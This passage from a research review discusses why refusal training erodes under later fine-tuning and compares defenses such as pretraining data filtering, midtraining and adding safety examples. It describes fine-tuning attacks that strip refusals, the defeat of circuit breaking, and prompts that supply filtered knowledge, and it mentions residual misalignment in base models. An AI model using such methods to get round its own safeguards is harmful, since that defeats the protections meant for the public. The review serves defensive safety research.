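A model that doesn't know how to do something dangerous is less of a threat if it stops refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked those from the final stage of pretraining. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

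Questions on related but much less sensitive biology served as a safe way to measure dangerous knowledge. The filtered models largely resisted relearning this material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

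Explanations of erosion differ on whether later training pulls a model back toward its pretraining or disrupts a thin layer of refusal. Under either explanation, a model has no dangerous knowledge to recover if that knowledge was filtered out of its pretraining data.

Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, as it might if a model had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no defense the researchers tested survived fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Training on deliberately false biology documents didn't clearly improve on filtering. Computing power isn't a large obstacle for attackers either, since the 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training data would be harder to get, and note that the dataset and tests they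 used cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering is also suited only to harms that depend on specialized knowledge. A model doesn't need rare facts to lie to, flatter or threaten someone. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data reduced misalignment in Tice and colleagues' base model, but much of it remained.

### What each party can do

The table shows what each of the main options achieved in its own setting. The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the options.

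| Option | Problem it assumes | Measured benefit | Main cost or limit | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-spec midtraining | The prior works against alignment | Misbehavior of 4.3%, against 12.3% with SFT alone | Difficult to get right; can harm capabilities | The developer |
| SFT that explains reasons | Safety training covers too few situations | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% | Careful rewriting of the data | The developer |
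| Own answers mixed into alignment training | Repairing skills later undoes alignment | GPQA score of 69% instead of 48%, with misbehavior still low | About 30% more training examples | The developer |
| Safety examples in later training | Later data opposes or neglects refusal | Unsafe answers fell from about 58% to 6–7% with 1,000 examples | More refusals of harmless requests | The developer, or a willing customer |
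| Filtering pretraining data | Refusal can't protect dangerous knowledge | Resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Requires new pretraining; fails if a prompt supplies the knowledge | The developer, before release |

A developer that controls every training stage can use all of these options and least needs to know which explanation is right. If later training is mostly reinforcement learning, the developer can include harmful requests and reward good responses to them. It can also mix safety and capability data so that no late stage trains on capabilities alone.

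A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API has fewer options, because it doesn't choose the customer's data. It can still add safety examples, screen the data and test the finished model before releasing it to the customer. These measures don't require the customer to know anything about safety, and they can catch a customer who is acting in bad faith. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI's service already has some safeguards. A well-meaning customer who trains an open model independently can also mix in safety examples, and raise the learning rate gradually, as Qi and colleagues did. Natural refusals of the kind NEST produces would help these customers too, mostly because the model would start out safer.

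Defenses that depend on the content of later training are useless against an adversary who has the model's weights, because the adversary chooses that content. More durable refusals force the adversary to train on more examples, but often only a few hundred more. Filtering is the only option here that has withstood thousands of training steps, and it works only for knowledge that the adversary can't easily supply. If a model has dangerous capabilities that filtering can't remove, the remaining choice is whether to release the weights.

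Adding safety examples to later training makes sense under every explanation of erosion. They counteract a pull toward pretraining, give the model more practice with unlikely responses, strengthen a small safety change, and balance data in which the assistant always complies. The examples should include helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, to limit unnecessary refusals. Whatever the cause of erosion, it is also worth testing safety after the last stage of training and any quantization, because good results at an earlier stage don't guarantee that the released model is safe.

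The case for changing the prior through midtraining depends more on what causes the erosion. If the cause is conflict with pretraining, midtraining should make safety more durable, which could help each time someone fine-tunes the model. If the cause is the later data, midtraining may still produce a better-aligned model, but that model would lose its alignment as quickly as an ordinary one. A developer could test this with a fairly small experiment by bringing a midtrained model and an ordinary one to the same level of safety, fine-tuning both, and comparing how much safety each one loses.
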